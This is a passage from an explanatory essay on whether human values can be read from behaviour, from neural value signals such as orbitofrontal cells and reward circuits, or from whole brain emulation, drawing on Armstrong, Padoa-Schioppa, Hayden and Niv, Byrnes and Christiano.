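Armstrong soon gave up this definition. *Toy model piece #1: Partial preferences revisited* (2019) explains that the definition cannot express a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is", because it compares two fixed values and smiles come in any number. Armstrong replaced it with a *preorder*, a ranking that may leave some pairs of worlds unranked, but concedes that a preorder is further from the way people think. This is a weakness in a theory meant to read preferences from people's mental models.

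To collect partial preferences, Armstrong would ask people short hypothetical questions, because a long conversation could create new preferences. He would then extend each preference to cases the person has not considered, weight it by how strongly they hold it, and add the results into one utility function, with meta-preferences adjusting the weights. Armstrong calls this function a construction, and accepts that the facts about the brain do not require us to count these parts of a mental model as preferences.

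This method distinguishes the two diners. The first has a model in which cake tastes good, and the second has one in which other people think well of cake-eaters. But the models are hard to extract. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) questions how much of the work is hidden in this step, since the AI must extract both the preference and the model the person was using, and may need a general ability to interpret people before it can start.

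The same reply argues that human values appear only at a narrow range of levels of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics, and that an AI trained purely to predict people will move toward modeling them at a lower level. A commenter objected that this need not matter if the AI can express the values in lower-level terms, since people learn one another's values even though their brains encode things differently. The response was that the translation may hold only in familiar conditions. At present, "I want to be healthy" and a detailed specification of the right state for every organ may lead to the same treatment. With better technology, someone who wanted to be healthy might happily become a cyborg, which the specification would rule out.

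### Three kinds of access

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of access an observer might have to an agent. With *black-box* access, the observer can find out what the agent does in any situation but not how. *White-box* access reveals the algorithm, including its modules and the connections between them. *Structured white-box* access adds labels for what the modules do, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". A commenter compared plain white-box access to reading a program in which someone has replaced every name with a random string.

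Even complete knowledge of behaviour does not identify the algorithm behind it, if only because a programmer can always add steps that do nothing. Observers can narrow down the candidates by preferring simple algorithms, but the parts of even a fully known algorithm can be labelled in several ways. In Armstrong's diagram, the belief and preference modules both receive observations and both feed the action selector, so swapping their labels leaves the structure intact. An observer can also shrink both modules to bare wires and call everything else the action selector. Preferring simplicity does not rule out this labelling, because it is simpler than the sensible one. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved a theorem to similar effect.

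This happens easily with the diner's 9 and 3. One observer calls the numbers preferences. Another calls them beliefs about how tasty each dish is, and attributes to her a single preference for tasty food. A third says she has no preferences about food, only a rule for picking the larger number. All three agree about every step of the mechanism, but they would help her in different ways if they learned that her memory of the orange was mistaken. The second would correct the number, while the first might regard that as tampering with her values.

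Armstrong proposes adding assumptions based on what people already mean by words like "preference" and "belief". For instance, preferences normally change more slowly than beliefs, and sudden changes in preferences tend to accompany personal crises. Each assumption rules out some labellings, but someone has to supply it, because it cannot be learned by observing the mechanism. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few assumptions are enough. In the pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so mixed together that even a great many assumptions would not separate them.

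One commenter raised a more basic doubt and asked, "what if none of the variables, functions, etc. corresponds to 'preferences'?" The commenter suggested that preferences might be a function of the agent's variables that only observers calculate. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thought they might still be a natural category once people put some effort into defining them.

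This concedes much to the whole-person view. But if preferences are a function of internal variables, the observer still has to know those variables, even though no single one of them is a preference. The diner's liking for cake could depend on her memories, expectations and way of comparing dishes without being stored in any one place. The claim that values depend on the cognitive process still stands despite the commenter's question, but the stronger claim that they are parts of it needs evidence that the process has such parts.

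### Recovering the procedure from behaviour

Nobody can yet read a cognitive procedure directly from a living human brain, so researchers mostly infer it from people's choices. They have become much better at predicting those choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) gathered 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and transcribed the experiments into ordinary language. They then trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur. They left the original model's parameters unchanged and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of its size.

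Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, psychologists' specialised models 0.56, and Llama without the training 0.58. Centaur typically gave the real choice a probability of about 64 per cent, and the specialised models about 57 per cent. Centaur scored better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one.

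Centaur also predicted people's choices better than the specialised model when tasks were changed. It scored 0.51 against 0.61 (lower is better) when a task's story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and 0.42 against 0.98 when a third option was added to a task with two. In another test, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64 per cent accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35 per cent, so it had picked up something specific to humans. Its training also made its internal states better at predicting brain scans, though the training data included no brain data.

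Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers object that a language model can match people's choices without working the way people do. This is a strong objection to reading values from the procedure. In Armstrong's terms, Centaur is a very good black-box model of people. Researchers can examine Centaur's internal workings, but they may find Centaur's way of predicting a habit rather than the habit itself. The brain-scan result is some evidence of a resemblance, but two systems can carry similar information and use it differently. Binz and colleagues themselves present Centaur as a tool for developing theories of cognition.

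Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) went to the opposite extreme in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, using networks small enough to understand. A recurrent network carries numbers forward from one choice to the next, and theirs often carried only one to four. They fitted the networks to individual monkeys, rats and mice learning which of two actions brought rewards, and compared them with more than 30 established models. In every dataset, a network predicted the animals' choices best, and each network outperformed all the established models that carried as many numbers forward as it did.

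When there are two actions and only one number is carried from trial to trial, a graph can show the whole procedure. That number, the state, is the animal's current preference, *L* = log(probability of action 1 ÷ probability of action 2), and the graph shows how much *L* changes after each combination of action and reward. Ji-An and colleagues used such graphs to find patterns that the established models had missed, including varying learning rates and a tendency to repeat actions that depends on the animal's current state.

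They also tested the method on simulated agents whose algorithms they knew. The networks predicted these agents as well as the true algorithms did, and the best network had the right number of quantities. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the quantities are labelled correctly. *L*, the animal's leaning, describes what it will probably do next, and it could come from expected reward, habit or both.

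The method also needs a lot of data. A network needed 500 to 3,000 choices from one subject before it outperformed the simpler models. In one of the mouse tasks, training a large network on all the animals and then training a small one to imitate it for a single animal cut the requirement from 3,000 choices to 350. This two-step training also made it practical to study people, who made only 150 to 200 choices each in three larger datasets. The best networks for them carried 5 to 20 numbers, which is too many to draw on a page.

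Eckstein and colleagues dealt with the naming problem by building some of the labels into their model's structure. In their best model, one part receives only past rewards, another receives only past actions, and the model adds their outputs together. The first part's output must therefore concern reward, and the second part can only capture patterns of repetition. This is a structural assumption of the kind Armstrong wanted, and the model predicted choices as well as an unrestricted network did, with both getting 68.3 per cent right. For simple choices, then, researchers can separate a response to reward from a habit using behavioural data alone. But the rewards were points that the experimenters had chosen, so the model describes how people pursued points and not how much they cared about them.

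## The view that values are signals in neural circuits

On the circuit view, the brain contains a *value signal*, neural activity that represents how much an option is worth to the animal or person. Neuroscientists could therefore, in principle, measure how much a person cares about something. To find out how much the diner likes cake, an observer would show her a slice and record from the cells that carry the signal.

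Supporters of the view disagree about which neural signals are values. The neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa studies cells that respond to the options while an animal is choosing. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes look instead at the reward signals that the brain learns from.

### Cells that follow the value of an offer

In Padoa-Schioppa's experiments, a monkey chooses between two drinks in varying amounts. If it is indifferent between one drop of apple juice and two drops of peppermint tea, then a drop of apple juice is worth two drops of tea to that monkey. Researchers can use this exchange rate to express every offer in the same unit, then look for cells whose firing varies with an offer's value.

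In monkeys choosing between juices, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues have found three groups of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the brain just behind the eyes. *Offer value* cells track the value of one juice on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it. *Chosen value* cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey takes. *Chosen good* cells indicate which juice the monkey takes, but not how much of it. Offer values are the input a decision needs, and the other two signals describe its outcome, so Padoa-Schioppa thinks these cells may form a decision circuit.

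On this version of the view, an observer would record the diner's offer value cells while she looked at the counter and call their firing rates, suitably scaled, her values. Padoa-Schioppa said in a WashU Medicine news release that decisions about which career to choose or whom to marry "probably utilize this circuit", though experiments on monkeys choosing between juices are weak evidence for that.

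### Desires as rewards

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Schroeder starts from three familiar facts about desires: they move people to act, satisfying them is pleasant, and getting what one wants is rewarding. Schroeder argues that reward is the essential one. A reward in this sense is whatever sets off a kind of learning that makes the brain more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. On this view, to want something for its own sake is to have a brain that represents it as a reward, which means that representing it helps to produce the signal that drives this learning. Motivation and pleasure are normal effects of desire.

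On this theory, the diner wants her sister to be happy if representing her sister as happy contributes to the learning signal in the right way. She could want this even if she never acted on it. Her desire has the same content as it does at the intentional level, *that her sister be happy*, but a fact about her neural circuits determines whether she has it.

An observer would have to trace which representations feed the dopamine signal. Measuring bursts of dopamine would not be enough, because a slice of cake that the diner fully expected might produce hardly any, however much she loved it. Researchers can do some of this tracing in mice. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) found neurons that carry a value-like signal, and changes in that signal drive the dopamine cells.

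A person who could no longer learn from rewards would presumably still want lunch. Schroeder's definition implies that they would not, which is hard to accept unless they would also lose motivation and pleasure.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay defending this account, describes the learning subsystem as mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts out knowing little and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of mostly fixed rules that evolved because they helped our ancestors. It trains the learning subsystem by producing rewards and other signals for things like food, warmth, play and company.

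Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits called *Thought Assessors*. Each one receives input from many neurons and learns to predict one response of the steering subsystem, such as crying, goosebumps or fleeing. Connections that help the prediction survive, while the others weaken. Eventually, a researcher who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague can feel ashamed at the thought of the colleague's opinion, even though the response evolved long before there were scientists and the steering subsystem has no concept of one. One assessor predicts the *valence* of a thought, roughly how rewarding it is. This resembles Worley's suggestion that values are valence, but Byrnes also gives an account of how new things acquire it.

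Byrnes's account describes two things that an observer could count as values. The rules of the steering subsystem are largely common to the species, so an observer who read them would learn that the diner likes sweet food and company, but little that distinguishes her from other customers. The valence assessor would give a more personal list, including this café's cake and her sister's good opinion. It might also mark the thought of being someone who turns down cake as good, so the list could reflect her wish that she did not want the cake. The assessor's list is closer to what people usually mean by someone's values.

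The Asterisk essay cites some encouraging evidence. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain can have many separate teaching signals. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches an older bird's song, which shows that a brain can generate a reward signal by comparing its own performance with something it has learned. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. But the essay says that Byrnes's proposals are not fully worked out biologically or algorithmically, and nobody can yet locate the diner's valence assessor and read it.

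### Stimulating the cells in monkeys

Padoa-Schioppa's version has had the most direct tests. Cells whose firing varies with value might not influence choice, so Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, used an electric current to alter activity in the orbitofrontal cortex of three monkeys and observed their choices.

Cells for different juices are mixed together, so an electrode cannot stimulate only the apple juice cells. In one experiment, Ballesta and colleagues therefore showed two monkeys the offers one after the other. A strong current, usually 125 microamperes, during the first offer made the monkeys favour the second (29 sessions), and the same current during the second offer made them favour the first (25 sessions). The team concluded that the current had interfered with the valuation of the offer on the screen.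 Stimulation during the second offer, when the monkeys could compare the two, also made choices more variable. These effects disappeared at 25 microamperes.

The other experiment used a weaker current of 50 microamperes and relied on *range adaptation*. An offer value cell adjusts to the offers it has met in a session, using its full range of firing rates to cover the range of values available. The same few extra spikes therefore stand for more value when that range is wide. If the current adds spikes equally to the cells for both juices, it should push the monkey towards the juice with the wider range:

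change in relative value of A = (added firing ÷ firing range) × (value range of A − value range of B) ÷ value of one unit of B

Suppose one drop of A is worth two drops of B, and the current raises firing by a tenth of its range. If a drop of B counts as one unit of value, and the offers of A span 4 units and those of B span 10, the current adds 0.4 to the value of A and 1.0 to the value of B. The monkey should then be indifferent between one drop of A and 1.4 drops of B, instead of 2.

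Ballesta and colleagues tested this in 97 sessions with two monkeys, stimulating in about half of the trials. After they excluded one outlying session, the shift in choices correlated with the difference in ranges, with a coefficient of at least 0.34. The correlation was in the direction they had predicted, but it left much of the variation between sessions unexplained.

A referee suggested a simpler explanation in the *Peer Review File* published with the paper. Monkeys confused by the current might have fallen back on whichever juice they usually chose, which tended to be the one with the wider range. But the effect was still present, and if anything larger, in the 31 sessions where the monkeys had split their choices almost evenly. Ballesta and colleagues also ran 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions with the same juices and the electrode left in place, changing only the ranges, and the bias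 typically shifted as predicted. The juices and the position of the electrode are therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

Another referee doubted that the first experiment showed where the brain compares values, because a strong current can also affect nerve fibres that only pass through the area. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, therefore used currents of only 5 to 15 microamperes. Across 42 sessions with stimulation during the second offer, choices became more variable, but the relative value of the juices did not change systematically. Across 49 sessions with stimulation during the first offer, variability did not increase. The cortex seems to contribute to comparing values as well as representing them.

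The referee had also argued that if the comparison took place there, the value of the first offer should still be present while the monkey looked at the second. The team replied that offer value cells do not keep firing through the delay between offers. The memory of the first offer's value may be in the strengths of connections, or elsewhere in the brain. Someone who recorded these cells during the delay could therefore miss the value of a juice that the monkey was about to choose.

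### Switching the area off in rodents

If values in the orbitofrontal cortex drive choices, then silencing the area should disrupt those choices, and in mice it does. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) trained mice to choose between water and sugar water, using smells to indicate which drink was on each side and how much of it there was. They then silenced the lateral orbital area by using light to activate inhibitory neurons. This area seems to be the rodent counterpart of the region Padoa-Schioppa studies in monkeys.

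All seven mice chose less consistently with the area silenced, and the relative value of the drinks rose or fell erratically from session to session. Most of the mice relied on simple patterns, such as favouring one side or basing each choice on the previous one. The light used for silencing had no appreciable effect on three control mice whose neurons did not respond to it.

An experiment in rats gave the opposite result. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues had six rats choose between different numbers of flavoured pellets on touchscreens. On average, the rats were indifferent between one pellet of the flavour they preferred and about 1.65 pellets of the other. Silencing the medial orbitofrontal cortex left this ratio almost exactly the same, although the test could have detected a change of about a tenth. It did not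 make choices more variable either. The silencing evidently worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task that depends on this area. In an earlier study, the group had silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, also without affecting choice.

Gardner and colleagues suggest that several overlapping circuits can support the same choices. Kuwabara and colleagues suggest that small differences between tasks may lead animals to use different mechanisms. Either explanation would make it harder to read values by monitoring one small area. Other regions also carry value-related activity, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that interfering with the medial prefrontal cortex, the dorsomedial striatum or the mediodorsal thalamus also affects decisions.

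Even where the area matters, the code differs between species. Kuwabara and colleagues recorded 717 cells in eight mice and found that offer value cells mostly tracked the value of the offer on one side, whichever drink it was. In monkeys, such cells track the value of a particular juice. An observer who used the monkey scheme on a mouse would therefore look for the wrong signal, such as the value of sugar water, in most of these cells.

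### Does the signal depend on the alternatives?

Ideally, the diner's cells would respond to cake the same way whether the alternative was fruit or soup. Neuroscientists call this *menu invariance*. It matters because if each option keeps the same value on every menu, someone who always picks the option with the highest value cannot prefer cake to fruit, fruit to soup, and soup to cake.

Studies conflict on how much the response of orbitofrontal neurons to a reward depends on the alternative. In 1999, Tremblay and Schultz reported that these neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, but strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. In 2008, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found responses that were more stable across pairs of juices. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues showed monkeys two options in turn and found that many neurons encoded the difference between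 their values once the second appeared (*Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, 2019).

These results may be partly compatible. Different cells could carry the value of an offer and the difference between offers, and a cell could ignore the alternative on each trial while adapting to the offers of the whole session. But adaptation alone makes it harder to read a value from a cell's firing rate. Suppose a cell's rate can range from zero to some maximum, and it is firing at half that maximum. If the offers have ranged from 0 to 4, this means a value of 2, and if they have ranged from 0 to 10, it means 5. The observer would have to know what the diner had recently been offered, and would still need her choices to set the units.

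### Hayden and Niv's case against value

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not use value signals for most choices. They define value strictly, as a single number for the worth of a specific item, on a common scale that covers food, water, free time and everything else. The number must describe the item itself, not just its rank among the alternatives. Value in this sense differs from the *V* of the standard dopamine model, which covers all the reward still to come. They accept that the brain can calculate an item's worth when it has to, but deny that it does so by default.

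They object to the recordings because too many other things vary with value. A valuable option attracts attention, excites the animal, makes it act more vigorously and teaches it more. Researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with what they call value. A cell could also represent which reward is coming, rather than how valuable it is. If such a cell fires at a different rate for each of three rewards, and the rates are unrelated to value, they can fall in six possible orders. One order rises with value and one falls with it, so a third of such cells would seem to track value by chance.

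Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If cells represent how much an option is worth, their response to two new offers of 0.1 ml of juice together should resemble their response to a single offer of 0.2 ml. Their response to an option should also stay the same when experimenters make it more popular without making it better, for example by mere exposure. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run the first part of the test. On the second part, they report that orbitofrontal activity does change with such preferences.

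Hayden and Niv acknowledge that the second part faces what they call the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". Separating value from preference requires cases where the two differ, but researchers can measure value only through preference. The problem also affects Hayden and Niv's own test, since a defender could say that exposure really does make the option worth more to the animal.

#### Choosing without values

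Hayden and Niv argue that people can compare unlike things, such as apples and oranges, without value signals, because they often use *heuristics*, simple rules that do not require an overall score. Someone looking for a flat might compare the rents, and consider the neighbourhoods only if the rents are similar. In experiments that let people choose what information to see, people tend to compare the options one attribute at a time rather than finish with one option before moving to the next.

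Such rules can produce choices that no set of values could. Suppose the café sells today's cake for £6, yesterday's for £5 and two-day-old cake for £4. The diner takes the fresher of two cakes if it is at least two days fresher, and otherwise the cheaper. She will take yesterday's cake over today's, the oldest over yesterday's, and today's over the oldest. Assigning one number to each cake cannot reproduce these choices, although her rule is definite and a brain could easily follow it.

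Animals can also learn a policy, or what to do, without learning what each option is worth. In an *actor-critic* model, the critic predicts how much reward to expect from the situation as a whole. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than predicted and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up always taking the third, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. That earns as much juice as possible, but one couldn't tell from the weights that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

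Some human behaviour looks as if people have learned which option to choose without learning what it is worth. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned to choose the better of two options that sometimes brought rewards, and the better of two that sometimes brought punishments. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to take the punishing one. This is a plain mistake in terms of worth, but it makes sense if they had learned to take one option in each pair and avoid the other. Hayden and Niv concede that valuation models with range adaptation can explain some other effects of context. Collins's tally of past choices, discussed in the previous section, is another example of a process that can guide choices without recording what the options are worth.

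### The replies, and the dispute in 2025 and 2026

The stimulation experiments are the best answer to the objection that the evidence is merely correlational. If the cells only registered excitement after the monkey had decided, stimulating them should not have shifted its choices towards the juice with the wider range. But the experiments do not show that the cells represent worth in Hayden and Niv's strict sense. Cells that encoded a preference relative to recent offers could produce the same shift, and the prediction of that shift depends on the cells encoding preference in this relative way.

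Evidence also counts against the suggestion that cells only represent which reward is coming. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) let monkeys choose between bundles of two rewards as they gradually became full. The monkeys lost interest in some rewards faster than others, and the responses of orbitofrontal neurons followed this change, which would not have happened if the responses were fixed labels for each reward. Attention and excitement could still have declined along with value, so this does not rule out every alternative.

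In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) trained 20 artificial networks of 256 units on five kinds of choice, using only rewards as feedback. All 20 developed units resembling offer value, chosen value and chosen good cells, although nobody had assigned the units these roles. The training algorithm improves a policy directly, so learning a policy does not prevent a network from also representing values.

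However, the simulation gives limited support to the claim that *brains* represent values. The best choice in these tasks depends on the type, amount and probability of each reward, so calculating value works very well. The training also required one of the networks' outputs to predict future reward. Networks that had to choose between flats, or between the diner's cakes, might have developed something other than representations of value.

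The simulation also suggests that values could be read from the strengths of connections between neurons. Battista and colleagues trained another 50 networks, varying how much one good was worth, and found that the strengths of the connections carrying information about that good closely matched the value inferred from the networks' choices (R² = 0.84). If brains work this way, the diner's liking for cake is stored in the strengths of her neural connections even when no cake is in sight, and becomes a signal only when she considers an offer. Reading her values from recordings of her cells would then require presenting each option to her, whereas a complete map of her connections might, in principle, reveal values that no option had yet activated.

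Researchers do not agree on what the orbitofrontal cortex does. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, compares the value theory with the theory that the area represents the state of a task, including features the animal has to infer, such as which rule currently applies. Monkeys with damage to this area can still learn which objects bring food and remember what they learned before the damage, which is hard to explain if the area stores values. But monkeys with damage to its central part often keep choosing an object linked to a food they have just eaten their fill of, which suggests that this part helps update values.

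Value theorists have answered by distinguishing the values used in choice from those used in learning. Padoa-Schioppa holds that in principle the two "have nothing to do with one another". This protects the theory from the learning results, but it also separates Padoa-Schioppa's values from the reward signals that interest Schroeder and Byrnes. If the two are unrelated, the circuit level contains at least two candidates for the diner's values, and supporters of the circuit view have to choose between them. Barack describes the debate as lively and still open, with some researchers proposing a combined theory in which the orbitofrontal cortex updates the values of task states. Battista and colleagues do not assume that the orbitofrontal cortex acts alone.

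### If most choices do without values

If Hayden and Niv are right about most choices, Padoa-Schioppa's observer could still find offer values in some situations, perhaps including laboratory tasks in which an animal weighs amount against flavour hundreds of times a day. But for most of what the diner cares about, there would be no number to read. The observer could ask her to put a price on the cake, and her brain might then calculate one, in which case the observer would be measuring a value that the question had helped to produce. Different ways of asking often give inconsistent answers, which led the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic to propose that people construct their preferences when asked for them. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa found that the order of offers affects even monkeys, which favour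 the second of two juices.

Reading the diner's policy instead would not supply the missing information. The actor that learned to choose the third of four actions would provide no guidance on choosing among the other three if that action became unavailable. Similarly, a policy of taking cake would predict her lunches well, but someone ordering for her in a café without cake would learn little from it.

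The argument is weaker against Schroeder's and Byrnes's versions, because even an animal that learns policies directly needs rewards to learn from. Hayden and Niv accept that adding up rewards of different kinds requires a common scale. So there could be a reward signal to read even if the brain never assigned a value to each dish on the counter. The signal might not explain the diner's present choices, because a policy can outlast the rewards that trained it, but it could still show what her brain currently treats as good.

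The remaining difficulty is whether what the brain treats as good is what the person values. The Asterisk essay describes addiction as a failure of internal teaching, in which the brain's evaluative machinery gets stuck or miscalibrated. Most addicts who want to quit would probably agree with this description. But if the reward signal were the person's values, it could not be miscalibrated about them, so anyone who describes addiction this way is judging the signal by some other standard.

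## The view that the brain should be copied and no algorithm attributed

That other standard could be the addict's own considered opinion. People who want to quit can usually tell a craving from something they value without knowing which neurons carry either. A fourth view relies on this ability. Its supporters would copy a brain in enough physical detail for the copy to think and talk as the person would, then ask it what it values. They would not have to find a value signal or decide whether the diner's 9 and 3 are preferences or beliefs.

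A copy of the diner's brain would contain whatever made her take the cake and whatever made her wish she did not want it, including mechanisms that no neuroscientist has identified. It could also consider situations she has never faced, such as losing her memory.

Copying a brain might require little theory. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue in *Whole Brain Emulation* that one mainly needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment. Engineers might build a working copy without knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, though they would still need some theory to recognise which data matter.

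### Christiano's formalization

Paul Christiano turned this idea into a precise goal for an AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for giving an AI a way to find out what is good instead of a list of good things. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, builds such a goal from two mathematical objects:

- *H* is a model of one person's brain, which Christiano defines through a search for a model that explains recordings of that brain.
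- *T* is an idealised computer with unlimited power, which *H* can use.

*H* works with *T* for as long as it likes and then outputs a number, *U*. The AI's goal is to make *U* as high as possible.

Nobody could build *T*, but the AI only has to reason about what *H* would do, as a mathematician can prove things about a program without running it.

Although a definition fixes *U*, its value can depend on what the AI does. *H* could use *T* to simulate our world, including the AI, and base the number on what the AI does there. Suppose *H* would output 0.9 if the AI cured diseases and 0.1 if it tortured people. An AI that aims at a high number then has a reason to cure diseases. Christiano hopes the AI could work this out long before it knew *U* in detail.

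A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of his proposal, doubted this. If the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a scrambled code from which no practical computer could recover them, it would in principle still define the same *H* and *U*. People would still expect torture to score badly under *U*, but the AI could not infer that from the definition. An AI with the raw recordings might be little better off until it could turn them into a usable model of a human. Christiano suggested that the AI could use people's models of one another, or ask people. The commenter replied that nobody knows how to formalise "torture" well enough to answer such an AI's questions.

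Christiano claims that the design was the first precise goal to be "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without any caveats would not obviously lead to disaster. He does not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. Its main attraction as a choice of level of description is that it attributes no utility function to the brain. The person's values enter only through what *H* decides to output.

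### Eleven levels of detail

Anyone who copies a brain has to decide what to include. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a *simulation*, which reproduces a system's outward behaviour, from an *emulation*, which also reproduces the causal process inside it. They describe a system by a state *x*, an input *I*, a rule *f* for the next state and a rule *g* for the output:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), output = *g*(*x*(*t*))

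A simulation gives nearly the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. An emulation must also follow the rule *f* when each of its states is paired with a state of the original.

An emulation can do this at any of eleven levels, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted from a scheme by John Fiala:

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | high-level representations and how the brain processes them |
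| 2. Brain regions | regions with different functions, and their connections |
| 3. Neural populations | average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking networks | the firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6. Metabolome | concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7. Proteome | concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
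| 8. Protein complexes | the states of assembled proteins |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | where in the cell the complexes are |
| 10. Single molecules | the positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11. Quantum | quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Level 1 is close to the cognitive level, levels 2 to 4 describe neural circuits, and the rest are biophysical. Models further down the list need much more computing power but less understanding of what the brain is doing.

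The plan works only if the copy can leave out the lowest levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore assume *scale separation*, which means that at some level the larger, slower processes are not sensitive to the details of the smaller, faster ones. Logic operations in a computer are separate from electric currents in this sense, so software that emulates an old computer can track bits and ignore the electronics. Turbulent fluids have no such separation, so predicting their large-scale motion requires simulating the small-scale motion too. The six-state brain met the condition of scale separation when its states were grouped into the pairs A, B and C.

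Nobody knows whether a human brain has such a cut-off, or where it would be. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough, though two thought a first emulation might need elements of level 8 or 9. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least level 4, and others said level 5. The copy needs that individual detail, because one that behaved like a typical human would reveal nothing about this diner.

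Exact prediction is probably impossible at any level of description. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors may grow. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, that the copy's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then do something the original might have done. This is enough to predict the diner's typical lunches, but if her considered values also depend on noise, two copies that meet the standard could reach different verdicts.

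### Flies, mice and people

Nobody can yet copy a brain this faithfully, even a fly's. Mapping the wiring has advanced furthest. In 2024 a consortium published a map of the 139,255 neurons in an adult female fruit fly's brain. In September 2026 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and others published a complete map of an adult male's central nervous system. It has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

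Wiring alone produces some recognisable behaviour. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of the female fly brain to a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. The model reduced neurons to simple spiking units and had no rules for changing their connections, so the fly could not form memories, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out. After the male map appeared, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies", after looking for the code behind these demonstrations and finding that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

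*科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a more careful model from that year's Society for Neuroscience meeting. Researchers linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. When they prompted the virtual fly to go left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns like those in living flies making similar movements.

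Comparing the insides matters because good behaviour is weak evidence of a good copy. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly, and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, although its makers call it "biologically meaningless". The same could happen with a copy of a person. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It might reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably invent one, and it could invent values just as easily.

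Copying a mouse brain is much further off. As of September 2025, the largest volume anyone had densely reconstructed was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust that mapping it would cost $200–300 million for images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. The second figure is probably out of date, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that AI has cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging.

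In humans, the largest comparable sample is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. Researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Simulations approaching the size of a human brain already exist, but they use simplified neurons and do not copy any particular person's wiring.

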